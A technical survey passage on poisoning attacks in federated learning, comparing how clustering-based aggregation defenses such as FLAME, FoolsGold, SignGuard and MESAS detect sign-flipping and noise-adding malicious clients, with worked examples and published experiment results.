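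The noise also had an average of 0.25 instead of zero. Averaging cannot cancel this shift because every malicious client pushes every parameter in the same direction. Half the clients add 0.25, so each parameter of the global model rises by 0.125 per round. Kritharakis and colleagues assume that malicious clients act without information from one another, but the clients' changes are still coordinated because they all use the same nonzero average.

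This constant shift is smaller than the random part for any one parameter, but it can change the network's signal much more. Suppose a unit adds up 400 positive inputs of similar size x, each multiplied by its own weight. The random parts of the weights mostly cancel, changing the total by about 0.22 × √400 × x, or roughly 4.5x. The constant parts all add, changing it by 0.125 × 400 × x, or 50x. This larger change is the same for every unit in the layer and depends only on the sum of the inputs, so the units' outputs no longer distinguish images except by overall brightness.

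That might be why Fashion-MNIST held up better than MNIST, even though both used the same kind of network and the same noise. A coat fills more of its picture than a sandal does, so brightness alone gives some information about which item is shown. This is a guess, and the Fashion-MNIST result varied the most, by about six points between runs.

Fereidooni and colleagues instead tested malicious clients that send "arbitrary updates", with no stated distribution or size. If these updates replaced the honest ones, as the description suggests, the average lost about half of each round's honest progress even before the noise had any effect. That loss alone would normally just slow training, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 46 points, so the random values were probably large compared with honest updates. The attack was still not especially strong, since clients that trained on randomly relabeled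 data in the same tests did more damage on MNIST and EMNIST, though slightly less on CIFAR-10.

"Noising" covers attacks of very different strengths, so the results do not really contradict one another. A report that a model withstood noising, or failed under it, means little without σ. The clearest test would fix the model and the share of malicious clients, then raise the σ of zero-mean noise step by step until the undefended model failed.

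### Does the noise build up over many rounds?

Noise from one round stays in the global model at the start of the next. Whether it accumulates depends on how quickly further training removes it.

Suppose each round of training removes a fraction r of the error already in the parameters, and the attackers then add either independent noise or a constant shift. If r is zero, the error from independent noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds, because later noise sometimes cancels earlier noise, while the error from a constant shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If r is above zero, both errors level off. The table gives the error after 36 attacked rounds, as a multiple of the error one round adds.

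| Error removed per round | Independent noise | Constant shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 36 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2 |

In a real network, r varies by direction. Training corrects only errors that raise the loss, so some noise can accumulate harmlessly in combinations of parameters that the model barely uses.

In the experiments of Kritharakis and colleagues, the attack lasted 36 rounds. On MNIST, accuracy under the plain average dropped sharply when the attack began and did not noticeably recover. The constant shift alone moved every parameter by 0.125 per round, which would have added up to 4.5 without any correction. Clients could correct it only slowly because they trained with Adam, which moves each parameter by roughly 0.001 per step at its default setting. Undoing a single round's shift would take about 125 steps in the same direction.

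Still, the lack of recovery doesn't prove that damage accumulated. Fresh noise of 0.22 per parameter would probably break the network every round even if training had repaired all the earlier damage. Stopping the attack at, say, round 30 would distinguish between the two explanations. If accuracy then returned within a round or two, little damage had accumulated.

The noise in Krauß and Dmitrienko's experiment was smaller and caused a half-point loss, but that loss might grow if the attack continued. Damage grows with the square of the noise, so the multiples in the table must also be squared. As a rough guide, a loss of half a point per round would level off at about 0.7 points if training removed half the error each round, and at about 2.6 points if it removed a tenth. With no correction, it would reach 18 points after 36 rounds. Krauß and Dmitrienko measured noising in only one round,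 so their result is consistent with any of these outcomes.

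## How do clustering defenses sort updates?

A clustering defense sorts the clients before the server averages their updates. Most designs follow the same recipe.

1. The server reduces each update to a set of features, which may be all of its entries, some of them or a few summary statistics.
2. It measures how far apart the clients' features are.
3. A clustering algorithm puts clients with similar features in the same group.
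4. The server chooses a group to trust, usually the largest.
5. It averages the updates in that group and discards the rest.

In the toy model, the three honest clients sent updates of (0.2, −0.1), (0.4, −0.3) and (0.3, −0.2). Suppose a fourth client sends (−0.4, 0.3), a flipped copy of client 2's update. Many defenses measure cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. It runs from 0 for updates that point the same way to 2 for opposite ones. The honest updates are within 0.02 of one another, and the flipped one is at least 1.98 from each of them. Clustering therefore groups the honest clients together, and their updates average (0.3, −0.2), the same as without the attack. A plain average of all four updates would be (0.125, −0.075).

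Real updates have millions of entries, and honest ones vary much more than these do. The defenses differ in which features they use, how they form groups and which group they trust.

### Three ways to form groups

k-means needs to know the number of groups, k, in advance. It places k centers, assigns each client to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its clients, and repeats the last two steps until no client changes groups.

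Agglomerative clustering starts with each client in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until it reaches the number of groups the user chose. With "average linkage", the distance between two groups is the average distance over all pairs of clients with one from each group.

Defenses that use these two algorithms usually set the number of groups to two, one for honest clients and one for malicious clients. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) points out two problems with this. If nobody is attacking, the algorithm still makes two groups, so the server throws away honest updates. If the attackers send several kinds of malicious update, one kind may end up in the same group as the honest updates.

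A small example shows both problems. Suppose the only feature is the length of each update, and five honest clients have lengths of 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. The tightest split into two groups separates the first two from the other three, so the server discards two honest clients. Now suppose four honest clients have lengths of 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4, and two attackers have lengths of 3.0 and 20. The tightest split isolates the attacker at 20 and leaves the attacker at 3.0 with the honest clients. An attacker can exploit this by using an extreme update as a decoy. In one illustration from Nguyen and colleagues, some malicious clients plant a backdoor while others send random models, and k-means groups the backdoored models with the honest ones.

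HDBSCAN finds the number of groups itself and can leave clients ungrouped. In effect, it links every two clients that are closer than some radius, then slowly shrinks the radius so that links disappear and large groups break up. When a piece that breaks off has fewer clients than a minimum set by the user, HDBSCAN treats those clients as outliers. It keeps roughly the groups that hold together over the widest range of radii. In the example with two attackers, it can keep the four honest clients together and leave out both attackers (3.0 and 20). An older algorithm, DBSCAN, works similarly but uses a single radius, which the user has to choose.

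### Clustering one parameter at a time

Auror, the oldest defense covered here, clusters the clients separately for each parameter. *AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) presents it for a system in which 30 users add a little noise to their gradients for privacy before sending them.

1. For each parameter, k-means splits the users into two groups according to the gradients they sent during the first ten epochs (passes over the training data).
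2. If the centers of the two groups are more than a threshold α apart, the parameter counts as "indicative".
3. On each indicative parameter, the users in the smaller group become suspects.
4. A user who is a suspect on more than half of the indicative parameters counts as malicious. The server removes these users and trains the model again without them.

In one test on handwritten digits, 30% of the users labeled their 7s as 8s. Auror found 64 indicative parameters, so it removed only users who were suspects on more than 32 of them. All 64 were in the network's last layer, which most directly influences the predicted class.

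If nobody attacks and the two cluster centers stay close together on every parameter, Auror treats no parameter as indicative and removes nobody. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless criticize it as a defense that always removes the smaller of two groups, and they illustrate this by running k-means on whole updates.

This protection depends on choosing α well. Shen and colleagues used 0.02 for the digits and 0.0045 for a set of German traffic signs, and a server would have to find a new value for a new dataset. Auror also checks only the first ten epochs, so it would miss a client that started attacking in the eleventh.

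### Clustering by direction

Later defenses mostly compare clients on many parameters at once, and several of them consider only the direction of an update.

The simplest clustering defense computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates, forms two groups by agglomerative clustering with average linkage, and averages the larger group. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) points out that an attacker can evade this defense by enlarging an update without changing its direction. An honest update multiplied by 100 has a cosine distance of zero from the original, so it is grouped with the honest updates and dominates their average.

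Their own defense, ClippedClustering, fixes this by shortening, or clipping, long updates before clustering. The maximum length is the median length of all the updates the server has received so far in training. If the median is 1 and an update has a length of 5, the server multiplies the update by 0.2. Clipping limits the harm an update can do if the server accepts it, but it doesn't affect how clients are grouped, because it leaves each update's direction unchanged.

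FLAME combines the same two ideas with HDBSCAN and a final dose of noise. In each round, the server takes these steps.

1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients.
2. It runs HDBSCAN with a minimum group size of just over half the clients, or 11 out of 20. At most one group can be that large, and every client outside it is an outlier.
3. It finds the median length of all the updates, including the rejected ones, and shortens any accepted update that is longer.
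4. It averages the accepted updates and adds the result to the global model.
5. It adds Gaussian noise to every parameter of the new global model.

FLAME's length limit adapts faster than ClippedClustering's because it uses only updates from the current round. Nguyen and colleagues found that honest updates get shorter as training goes on, so ClippedClustering's median over all rounds so far probably becomes too high in later rounds.

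The noise is there to erase any backdoor that survives the other steps. It is the same kind of noise that a noising client sends, but the server adds it after averaging, so nothing dilutes it. Its standard deviation is the median update length multiplied by

λ = (1/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Here ε and δ come from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one piece of data can affect a result. Smaller values give a stronger guarantee. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, which are ordinary choices in privacy research, λ is about 4.8. If the median update had a length of 1, every parameter would receive noise with a standard deviation of 4.8, which would wreck almost any network. A usable version of FLAME therefore needs a much larger ε, so its formal guarantee is weak.

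FLAME was also not designed to stop sign-flipping or noising. Nguyen and colleagues focus on backdoors because they think the server can defeat untargeted attacks by testing how well each client's model performs.

The FLAME paper is unclear about which vectors the defense compares. The text describes comparing updates, but the algorithm computes cosine distances between whole trained models. The difference matters because, as in the toy model, flipping an update reverses its direction but barely changes the direction of the whole model. Anyone who tests FLAME against update flipping should state which vectors they compared.

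FreqFed, the defense from Fereidooni and colleagues, also feeds cosine distances to HDBSCAN, but it computes them after applying the discrete cosine transform to each client's parameters. This transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves capture broad trends in the list, and high-frequency waves capture rapid changes from one entry to the next.

FreqFed arranges the results in a square grid with the lowest frequencies in one corner and keeps only a triangle at that corner, about an eighth of the entries. It computes cosine distances between the entries kept from each model, clusters the models with HDBSCAN and averages those in the largest group. Fereidooni and colleagues say they focus on low frequencies because most of the energy in a model's weights is there and because networks tend to learn low-frequency patterns first.

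In its standard form, the transform preserves all lengths and angles. If FreqFed kept every frequency, its cosine distances would be the same as without the transform, so any benefit must come from which frequencies it keeps. That choice is somewhat arbitrary, because the order of the neurons in a layer usually has no meaning and a different order would give different frequencies. The server can still compare clients, because they all start from the same global model and share its neuron order. FreqFed's algorithm, like FLAME's, takes whole trained models as input, so a flipped update may be harder to detect than if the server subtracted the global model first.

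### Treating similarity as suspicious

FoolsGold also measures cosine similarity, but it gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, designed it against an attacker who creates many fake clients, or sybils. An attacker with enough sybils can outnumber the honest clients, which makes the largest group the wrong one to trust. But sybils share a goal, so their updates should resemble one another more than honest updates do.

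FoolsGold forms no groups. It gives each client a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the client's update by it.

1. The server adds up all the updates each client has sent so far. Random variation partly cancels in these totals, which makes a shared goal easier to see.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals, using only the network's output layer and giving more importance to the parameters that matter most there.
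3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client.
4. If an honest client happens to resemble a sybil, the server reduces the similarity it holds against the honest client. Fung and colleagues call this step "pardoning".
5. Each client's weight is one minus its highest remaining similarity. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then pushes them toward 0 or 1 with a logit function.

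At the setting Fung and colleagues used in their experiments, the last step, the logit, turns any rescaled weight below about 0.38 into 0 and any above about 0.62 into 1. Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, while two honest clients have a similarity of 0.1 to each other and 0.2 to the sybils. Pardoning reduces the 0.2 to about 0.04, so the honest clients' highest remaining similarity is 0.1 and their weight is 0.9. The sybils' weight is 0.02. Rescaling and the logit step then change the honest clients' weight to 1 and the sybils' to 0.

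FoolsGold doesn't need an honest majority, but it needs honest clients' updates to differ from one another. In the toy model the honest updates have similarities above 0.98, so FoolsGold could mistake honest clients for sybils. It also has no other malicious update to compare with a lone attacker's, and Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a defense against small numbers of attackers. Independent noise makes malicious updates less alike, so FoolsGold is more likely to treat them as honest.

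In their main experiments, Fung and colleagues tested a simpler version of the published algorithm, without the history of past updates or the weighting of important parameters. They evaluated those two parts separately.

### Clustering by summary statistics

Some attackers design their updates to look normal in both length and direction. The "A Little Is Enough" attack takes the average honest value of each parameter and shifts it by a fraction of the spread among honest clients. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, prove that the malicious update can be closer to the honest average than some honest gradients are. But the attack changes the signs of many parameters' values. For example, if the honest values for a parameter average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.05, shifting the average down by 0.3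 standard deviations gives −0.005.

Their defense, SignGuard, therefore counts signs. It applies two filters to the gradients in each round.

1. The length filter finds the median length and keeps gradients between 0.1 and 3 times as long.
2. The sign filter picks a random 10% of the parameters and computes what share of each gradient's entries there are positive, zero and negative. It clusters the clients on these three shares and keeps the largest group.

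The server averages the gradients that pass both filters, after shortening any that are longer than the median.

SignGuard's default clustering algorithm is Mean-Shift, which, like HDBSCAN, determines the number of groups from the data. It repeatedly moves each point to the average of its neighbors, toward denser regions, and groups the points that end up in the same place. Xu and colleagues say that k-means with two groups is enough if all the malicious clients send the same gradient.

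Flipping a gradient swaps its shares of positive and negative entries. If an honest gradient is 60% positive and 40% negative, the flipped one is 40% positive and 60% negative, which is easy to notice. If the honest gradient is evenly balanced, the shares stay the same after the flip. The length filter doesn't catch a plain flip either, because the gradient's length doesn't change. Xu and colleagues found that ResNet-18's gradients are close to balanced, and plain SignGuard let some flipped gradients through.

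Two variants deal with this by adding another feature. SignGuard-Sim adds cosine similarity, and SignGuard-Dist adds Euclidean distance. Both features compare a client's gradient with an estimate of the correct one. The server can use the combined gradient from the previous round as that estimate, or it can compare the client's gradient with every other client's and take the median result.

MESAS, the defense from Krauß and Dmitrienko, compares each client's model with the global model on six measures, so that an attacker has to imitate honest clients in several ways at once. It applies these measures to the whole model and to each layer.

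| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| EUCL | Euclidean distance from the global model |
| COS | Cosine distance from the global model |
| COUNT | Number of parameters that training increased |
| VAR | Variance of the parameters |
| MIN | Smallest change to any parameter, ignoring zeros |
| MAX | Largest change to any parameter |

COUNT is close to SignGuard's share of positive entries and has the same weakness when signs are balanced.

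MESAS first tests each measure for signs of an attack. It takes the median of the clients' values, which should be close to an honest value if most clients are honest, and checks whether the values above and below it are spread out similarly. Suppose seven clients' models are at distances of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 3.0 and 3.1 from the global model. The median is 1.1. The values below it are 0.13 away on average, and the values above it are 1.33 away. MESAS uses three standard statistical tests to compare the two sides' averages, variances and overall distributions, and also checks for any value more than three standard deviations from the mean.

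If a test is significant, agglomerative clustering splits the clients into two groups on that measure, and MESAS marks the smaller group as malicious. After checking every measure, MESAS removes the marked clients and repeats the process with the rest. It stops when no test is significant.

This loop addresses both objections to using two groups. When no test finds an attack, MESAS doesn't split the clients. When there are several attacks, it can remove them one after another. In the earlier example, it could remove the client at 20 on one pass and the client at 3.0 on the next.

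MESAS runs up to 456 tests per pass on a network with 18 layers, because it applies up to four tests to each of six measures, for the whole model and for every layer. If each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 456 tests on entirely honest clients would produce about four or five false alarms. The significance threshold therefore has to be strict, or MESAS will remove honest clients too.

### Using trusted data or known clients

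The server can avoid relying on an honest majority if it has something else to trust.

Kritharakis and colleagues give the server its own small, trusted dataset. The server runs every client's model on this data and records each model's loss. It then uses k-means to split the losses into two groups, with one center starting at the lowest loss and the other at the highest, and averages the models in the low-loss group.

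This method compares models by their loss rather than their parameters. With ten classes and cross-entropy loss, a model that assigns every class equal probability has a loss of about 2.3. If honest models have losses around 0.5 and a flipped model has a loss of 2.3 or more, the two groups are easy to separate even when honest clients are a minority, and in principle even when there is only one.

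The algorithm always makes two groups, so it discards honest models even when nobody attacks. That should do less harm here than in other defenses, because the discarded models are the ones that performed worst on the trusted data. Training could still suffer if the clients that sent those models held rare but useful examples that the trusted data lacked.

Kritharakis and colleagues leave out the full proof for their method and give only a sketch, in which the server keeps just the model with the lowest loss. The method they tested is more complicated because it averages a whole group of models.

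*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) needs no trusted data, but the server has to know at least two clients that are certainly honest. It uses these clients to decide how close together honest updates should be. Each round goes as follows.

1. The server reduces each update to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the updates differ most.
2. It measures the distances between the known honest clients and chooses one of the smaller ones as the radius for DBSCAN. With five known clients there are ten distances, and the server might take the third smallest.
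3. DBSCAN forms groups at that radius. The server trusts the group containing the two known clients whose distance set the radius. If DBSCAN left them ungrouped, the server normally trusts the group closest to them.
4. The server removes the other groups but keeps the ungrouped clients for now, because some may be honest clients with unusual data.
5. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the trusted group. These act as stepping stones, so that DBSCAN can connect nearby ungrouped clients to the group.
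6. The server runs DBSCAN again, throws away the artificial points and averages the real updates in the trusted group.

When a defense connects clients through a chain of neighbors, malicious clients could line up their updates so that each is close to the next and the chain leads away from the honest group. EnCAgg guards against this by accepting only updates within a fixed distance of a known honest client.

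The design is based on an observation by Zhang and colleagues that malicious updates usually differ more from honest ones than honest ones differ from one another. They also assume that attackers don't know how the server combines updates. Their attacker is therefore weaker than the one in the FLAME, FreqFed and MESAS papers, where the attacker may know the full defense.

FLAME's algorithm clusters all the clients together, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as dividing the clients into random groups before clustering each group.

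### What each defense assumes

| Defense | How it sorts clients | Needs an honest majority? | Other main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auror | k-means, two groups per parameter | Yes | A threshold suited to the dataset |
| FoolsGold | Lower weights for similar clients | No | Honest clients with different data |
| FLAME | HDBSCAN on cosine distances | Yes | A suitable noise level |
| SignGuard | Length filter and Mean-Shift on signs | Yes | Honest gradients with similar sign shares |
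| ClippedClustering | Agglomerative, two groups by direction | Yes | Honest updates with similar directions |
| FreqFed | HDBSCAN on low frequencies | Yes | Honest models with similar low frequencies |
| MESAS | Tests, then two groups, repeated | Yes | A suitable significance threshold |
| Loss-based clustering | k-means on losses, two groups | No | Trusted data and one honest client |
| EnCAgg | DBSCAN, twice | No | At least two known honest clients |

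The largest group can be malicious even when most clients are honest. Suppose 11 of 20 clients are honest, but their data differ so much that HDBSCAN splits these clients into groups of six and five. If the nine malicious clients form a single group, it is the largest, and a defense such as FreqFed would trust it. FLAME prevents this by requiring a group to have at least 11 members, but HDBSCAN might then find no acceptable group, or only one that mixes honest and malicious clients.

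Some defenses must also track clients from one round to the next. Auror counts how often it flags each client as suspicious, and FoolsGold's full version adds up each client's past updates. SignGuard treats every round separately, so it works even if gradients arrive anonymously.

All nine defenses need access to the individual updates or models, which ordinary secure aggregation hides. Nguyen and colleagues designed a version of FLAME that can compare clients without revealing their updates to the server. It uses secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method for computing on data that nobody can read.

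## Why do the two attacks stand out to a clustering algorithm?

Clustering can separate malicious clients only if their updates differ measurably from those of honest clients. Sign-flipping and model-noising both make updates differ, but in different ways.

Suppose 20 clients, nine of them malicious, train a ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters. Every honest update has a length of 1, and any two have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so half of an update's squared length comes from a direction common to all clients and the other half from the client's own data. The global model G has a length of 10 and is perpendicular to the updates. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 per parameter, which gives it a length of about 3.3.

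| What the client sends | Length of the update | Cosine with an honest update | Cosine with another update of its kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest update | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flipped update | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flipped parameters | 20 | −0.025 | 0.999 |
| Honest update plus noise | 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

### Flipped updates form a second group

Flipping one of two updates reverses the sign of their cosine similarity, but flipping both leaves it unchanged because the two minus signs cancel. Flipped updates are therefore as similar to one another as honest ones are, and the two groups point in opposing directions. The Euclidean distance is 1 between updates in the same group and 1.73 between updates in different groups. Checking the length of the updates doesn't reveal the attack, because every update still has a length of 1.

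A direction check can still detect a flipped update after rescaling, because rescaling leaves angles unchanged. A flipped update scaled to a hundredth of its normal size still has a cosine of −0.5 with the honest updates.

But the two groups are mirror images, so the server can't tell from their shape which one is honest. It has to use group size or outside information. *GShield* (2025), for example, assumes that the largest dense group of updates is honest.

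The gap between the groups also depends on how similar the honest updates are. If two honest updates have a cosine of c, an honest and a flipped update have a cosine of −c, so the gap is 2c. The example's value of 0.5 is optimistic. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) found that, under FedAvg with 50 clients per round, the average cosine between clients' updates fell close to zero after a small number of rounds. *SpectralKrum* (2025) also states that honest updates rarely cluster tightly in practice. With c = 0.05, the gap would be 0.1 instead of 1, and differences between the clients' data can shrink it further.

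### Flipped parameters are far from everything else

A client that flips its whole model sends the equivalent of the update −(2G + u). Since 2G has length 20 and u has length 1, this update has length √(400 + 1), or about 20. All nine malicious updates consist almost entirely of −2G, so they are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 400.5/401, or about 0.999.

The malicious updates are almost perpendicular to the honest ones, not opposite to them, because G is perpendicular to the honest updates. The small negative cosine, −0.5/20, comes from the flipped u. Assuming that G is exactly perpendicular makes little difference. If honest updates had a cosine of 0.1 with G, an honest and a malicious update would have a cosine of about −0.12, still far from 0.5.

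A defense can detect this attack from the length of the updates alone. SignGuard, the defense from Xu and colleagues, rejects any gradient more than three times the median length, and these updates are 20 times the median length. A defense can also detect the attack from direction alone, because nine almost identical updates form a group that is easy to identify.

### Noise is perpendicular to almost everything

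When one of two vectors is random noise, about half of the products that the server adds up for their cosine are positive and half are negative, so they mostly cancel. For two random vectors with d entries, the sum typically grows with √d, while the product of their lengths grows with d. The cosine therefore shrinks as

1/√d

That is 0.1 for 100 parameters and 0.0003 for 11 million, which puts the angle within about 0.02 degrees of a right angle.

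The result is standard, and the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the same 1/√d. A server with 20 clients compares 190 pairs, so rare exceptions matter as well as the typical pair. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives how extreme the largest and smallest angles among many random vectors become. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proves a version in which only one of the two vectors is random and the other is fixed, which covers noise compared with an honest update.

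Adding noise therefore makes an update longer without turning it toward any other client's update, so the honest part accounts for less of it. The noised update has a length of √(1 + 11), or about 3.46, and its cosine with an honest update falls from 0.5 to 0.5/3.46, or about 0.14. The cosine between two noised updates is 0.5/12, or about 0.04, because both are longer.

The noised updates are less similar to one another than to the honest ones, so they don't form a group by direction. Their lengths, however, are almost identical, because the length of random noise barely varies in high dimensions. Here it varies by about 0.0007 from client to client, so all nine noised updates have a length very close to 3.46.

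If the malicious clients agree to add the same noise, they form a tight group instead, with a cosine of 11.5/12, or 0.96. The shared noise doesn't cancel in the average, but it makes the attackers easy to recognize by the direction of their updates.

### Why a forced split can miss noised clients

When agglomerative clustering with average linkage divides the clients into two groups, it first merges the 11 honest clients, which are 0.5 apart in cosine distance. An honest and a noised client are 0.86 apart, while two noised clients are 0.96 apart, so each noised client is closer to the honest group than to another noised client. Eight of the nine noised clients therefore join the honest group one at a time, and the algorithm stops with one group of 19 clients and one group of one.

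k-means does no better on these updates. It tries to minimize the total squared distance between clients and the center of their group. Separating all nine noised clients from the honest ones gives a total of 97, while isolating a single noised client gives 92, so k-means prefers the wrong answer.

A density method such as DBSCAN can leave the noised clients out of every cluster. With a radius of 0.6, it links the honest clients and marks all nine noised clients as outliers, because none of them has another client within that radius. HDBSCAN reaches the same result by shrinking the radius. Once the radius falls below 0.86, the noised clients drop off one by one, while the honest clients stay grouped until it reaches 0.5.

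An experiment by Li and colleagues, who proposed ClippedClustering, is consistent with this weakness of forced splits. They trained a CIFAR-10 model on IID data using FedAvg and 20 clients, five of which added noise. Plain two-group clustering by cosine ended at 10.00% accuracy, and the same method reached 78.82% when long updates were shortened first. Shortening doesn't affect the grouping, so noised updates probably got into the trusted group under both methods, and shortening made them harmless. The noise had an average of 0.1, rather than zero as in the worked example, which gives the noised updates a little in common and should have made them easier to group.

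Two clusters are enough if the server clusters on the right feature. In the example, 11 clients send updates of length 1 and nine send updates of length 3.46, so any clustering algorithm can separate them by length alone. MESAS, Krauß and Dmitrienko's defense, similarly splits clients on one measure at a time.

Another solution is to compare clients by their whole pattern of similarities. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives each client a list of its similarities to every client, adjusted by subtracting averages, and runs DBSCAN on the Euclidean distances between these lists. In the example, without the adjustment, the lists of two honest clients are 0.71 apart, those of two noised clients 1.36, and those of an honest and a noised client 1.68. The noised clients are now closer to one another than to the honest ones because each has little similarity to any other client, so even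 a forced split into two groups would separate them from the honest clients.

### Comparing whole models changes the picture

FLAME's published algorithm computes cosine distances between whole trained models instead of updates. Honest and noised models all contain G, so the distances between them are small, but clustering depends mainly on how those distances compare with one another.

| Pair of clients | Distance between updates | Distance between whole models |
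|---|---|---|
| Two honest | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Honest and flipped update | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| Honest and flipped parameters | 1.02 | 1.995 |
| Honest and noised | 0.86 | 0.055 |
| Two noised | 0.96 | 0.10 |

An honest and a flipped client are three times as far apart as two honest clients in both columns, so HDBSCAN could still find two groups. Noise becomes much easier to detect when the server compares whole models, because an honest and a noised client are then 11 times as far apart as two honest clients, compared with 1.7 times when it compares updates. When two long vectors differ only slightly, their cosine distance is roughly proportional to the squared Euclidean distance between them, so it reflects the extra length of the noise as well as its direction.

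This works only if the server compares the clients' models with one another. Comparing each model with G, as one of MESAS's measures does, does not reveal a flipped update in this example, because G + u and G − u both have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with G.

### Which features react to which attack

The table shows how each attack changes five features in the example. The values in the row on signs hold if 52% of an honest update's entries are positive and the entries follow a bell curve.

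| Feature | Honest | Flipped update | Flipped parameters | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the update | 1 | 1 | 20 | 3.5 |
| Cosine with an honest update | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.025 | 0.14 |
| Share of positive entries in the update | 52% | 48% | Depends on G | 50.6% |
| Variance of the whole model's parameters | Normal | Unchanged | Unchanged | 11% higher |
| Cosine of the whole model with G | 0.995 | 0.995 | −0.995 | 0.945 |

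Adding independent noise to a model's parameters increases their variance by the variance of the noise, while flipping every sign leaves it unchanged. The honest models in the example have almost the same variance, so an 11% increase would stand out.

The share of positive entries is less reliable. Noise moves it toward 50%, because random values are as often positive as negative. When parameters are flipped, the share depends mostly on how many of G's parameters are negative, since −2G makes up nearly all of the update.

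A sign count cannot detect a flipped update that has equal numbers of positive and negative entries, and ResNet-18's gradients are close to that balance. Xu and colleagues tested SignGuard with a fifth of the clients flipping their gradients. SignGuard accepted the flipped gradients at the following average rates.

| Version of SignGuard | Honest gradients accepted | Flipped gradients accepted |
|---|---|---|
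| Sign counts only | 69% | 39% |
| With Euclidean distance | 76% | 24% |
| With cosine similarity | 76% | 10% |

With sign counts alone, flipped gradients made up about 12% of those the server averaged. Adding cosine similarity reduced this to about 3%.

Comparing signs position by position works much better than counting them over the whole update. In a faster version of MUDGUARD, clients send only the signs of their gradients, and the servers count the positions where two clients disagree. If the entries follow a bell curve, two honest clients with a cosine of 0.5 agree on about two-thirds of the signs, while an honest and a flipped client agree on only about one-third. This holds even if each update has equal numbers of positive and negative entries. Wang and colleagues report that discarding the sizes of the entries reduces clustering accuracy somewhat.

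### Strong noise is visible and weak noise does little

For a noising attacker, longer noise does more damage but is easier to detect. When nine of 20 clients add independent noise, the noise left in the global model after averaging is 15% as long as one client's noise. The honest part of the average update has a length of about 0.72.

| Noise length | Length of the noised update | Cosine with an honest update | Noise left after averaging |
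|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.04 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 3.3 | 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 1.5 |

Noise with a length of 0.3 would be hard to detect among ordinary differences between clients, but averaging leaves it only about 6% as long as the honest part. To match the honest part, each attacker would need noise with a length of 4.8, which would make its update almost five times as long as an honest one, and SignGuard's length filter would reject it. With 450 attackers among 1,000 clients, the noise would need a length of about 33.

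A flipping attacker has no such trade-off, since even a small flipped update points the wrong way.

How much noise stands out may change as training goes on. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) describes noise as most disruptive in later rounds, when honest updates are more concentrated. But Wang and colleagues argue that honest updates point in different directions once the model converges, so cosine similarity no longer separates honest clients from those sending Gaussian noise. Both can be true, because short vectors lie close together even if they point in every direction. Length should then be a better feature than cosine similarity, because honest updates have become shorter and noise of the same size is easier to notice.

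Length checks are less able to detect moderately long noisy updates when clients' data are non-IID, because honest updates then vary more in length. *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (2021) found this greater variation, compared with IID data, in tests on several networks and two datasets.

Noise also stops distinguishing attackers if honest clients add it too, as some do to protect their privacy. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) measured this effect for backdoor attacks. Without privacy noise, the attackers' updates were very similar to one another and less similar to honest ones. Adding the noise concentrated the cosine similarities for all pairs of clients near zero and made the distances between updates large and overlapping.

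## How well does clustering detect the two attacks in experiments?

Krauß and Dmitrienko ran the most direct test. For the attacked CIFAR-10 round described earlier, in which nine of the 20 clients were malicious, they measured how many clients each defense labeled correctly and how accurate the resulting global model was. Sign-flipping here means parameter flipping.

| Defense | Flipping: detection accuracy | Flipping: model accuracy | Noising: detection accuracy | Noising: model accuracy |
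|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HDBSCAN clustering | 100% | 63.57% | 80% | 63.48% |
| FLAME | 100% | 60.99% | 100% | 62.60% |
| FoolsGold | 100% | 63.57% | 0% | 63.07% |
| MESAS | 100% | 63.57% | 100% | 63.57% |
| No defense | – | 10.00% | – | 63.07% |

The plain version only runs HDBSCAN on the cosine distances between updates. Auror is missing from the table because it took 12 hours for one round, while the four defenses listed took 0.14 to 24 seconds.

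All four defenses labeled every client correctly under sign-flipping, which raised the model's accuracy by more than 50 points. Perfect detection of noising raised it by only half a point, so accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a defense caught the noised clients.

### Why FoolsGold catches flipped models but not noised ones

FoolsGold reduces the weight of any client whose update closely resembles another client's. Its effectiveness depends on how similar the attackers' updates are to one another compared with how similar the honest clients' updates are.

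In the earlier example with 20 clients, two honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and two flipped models have a similarity of 0.999. FoolsGold therefore gives honest clients a starting weight of 0.5 and attackers 0.001, and its last step changes these weights to 1 and 0.

Independent noise reverses the order. Two noised updates have a similarity of 0.04, so the attackers start with a weight of about 0.96, while the honest clients still start with 0.5. After rescaling and the final logit step, the attackers have a weight of 1 and the honest clients have about 0.59. The nine noised clients contribute 58% of the weight in the average, although they make up 45% of the federation.

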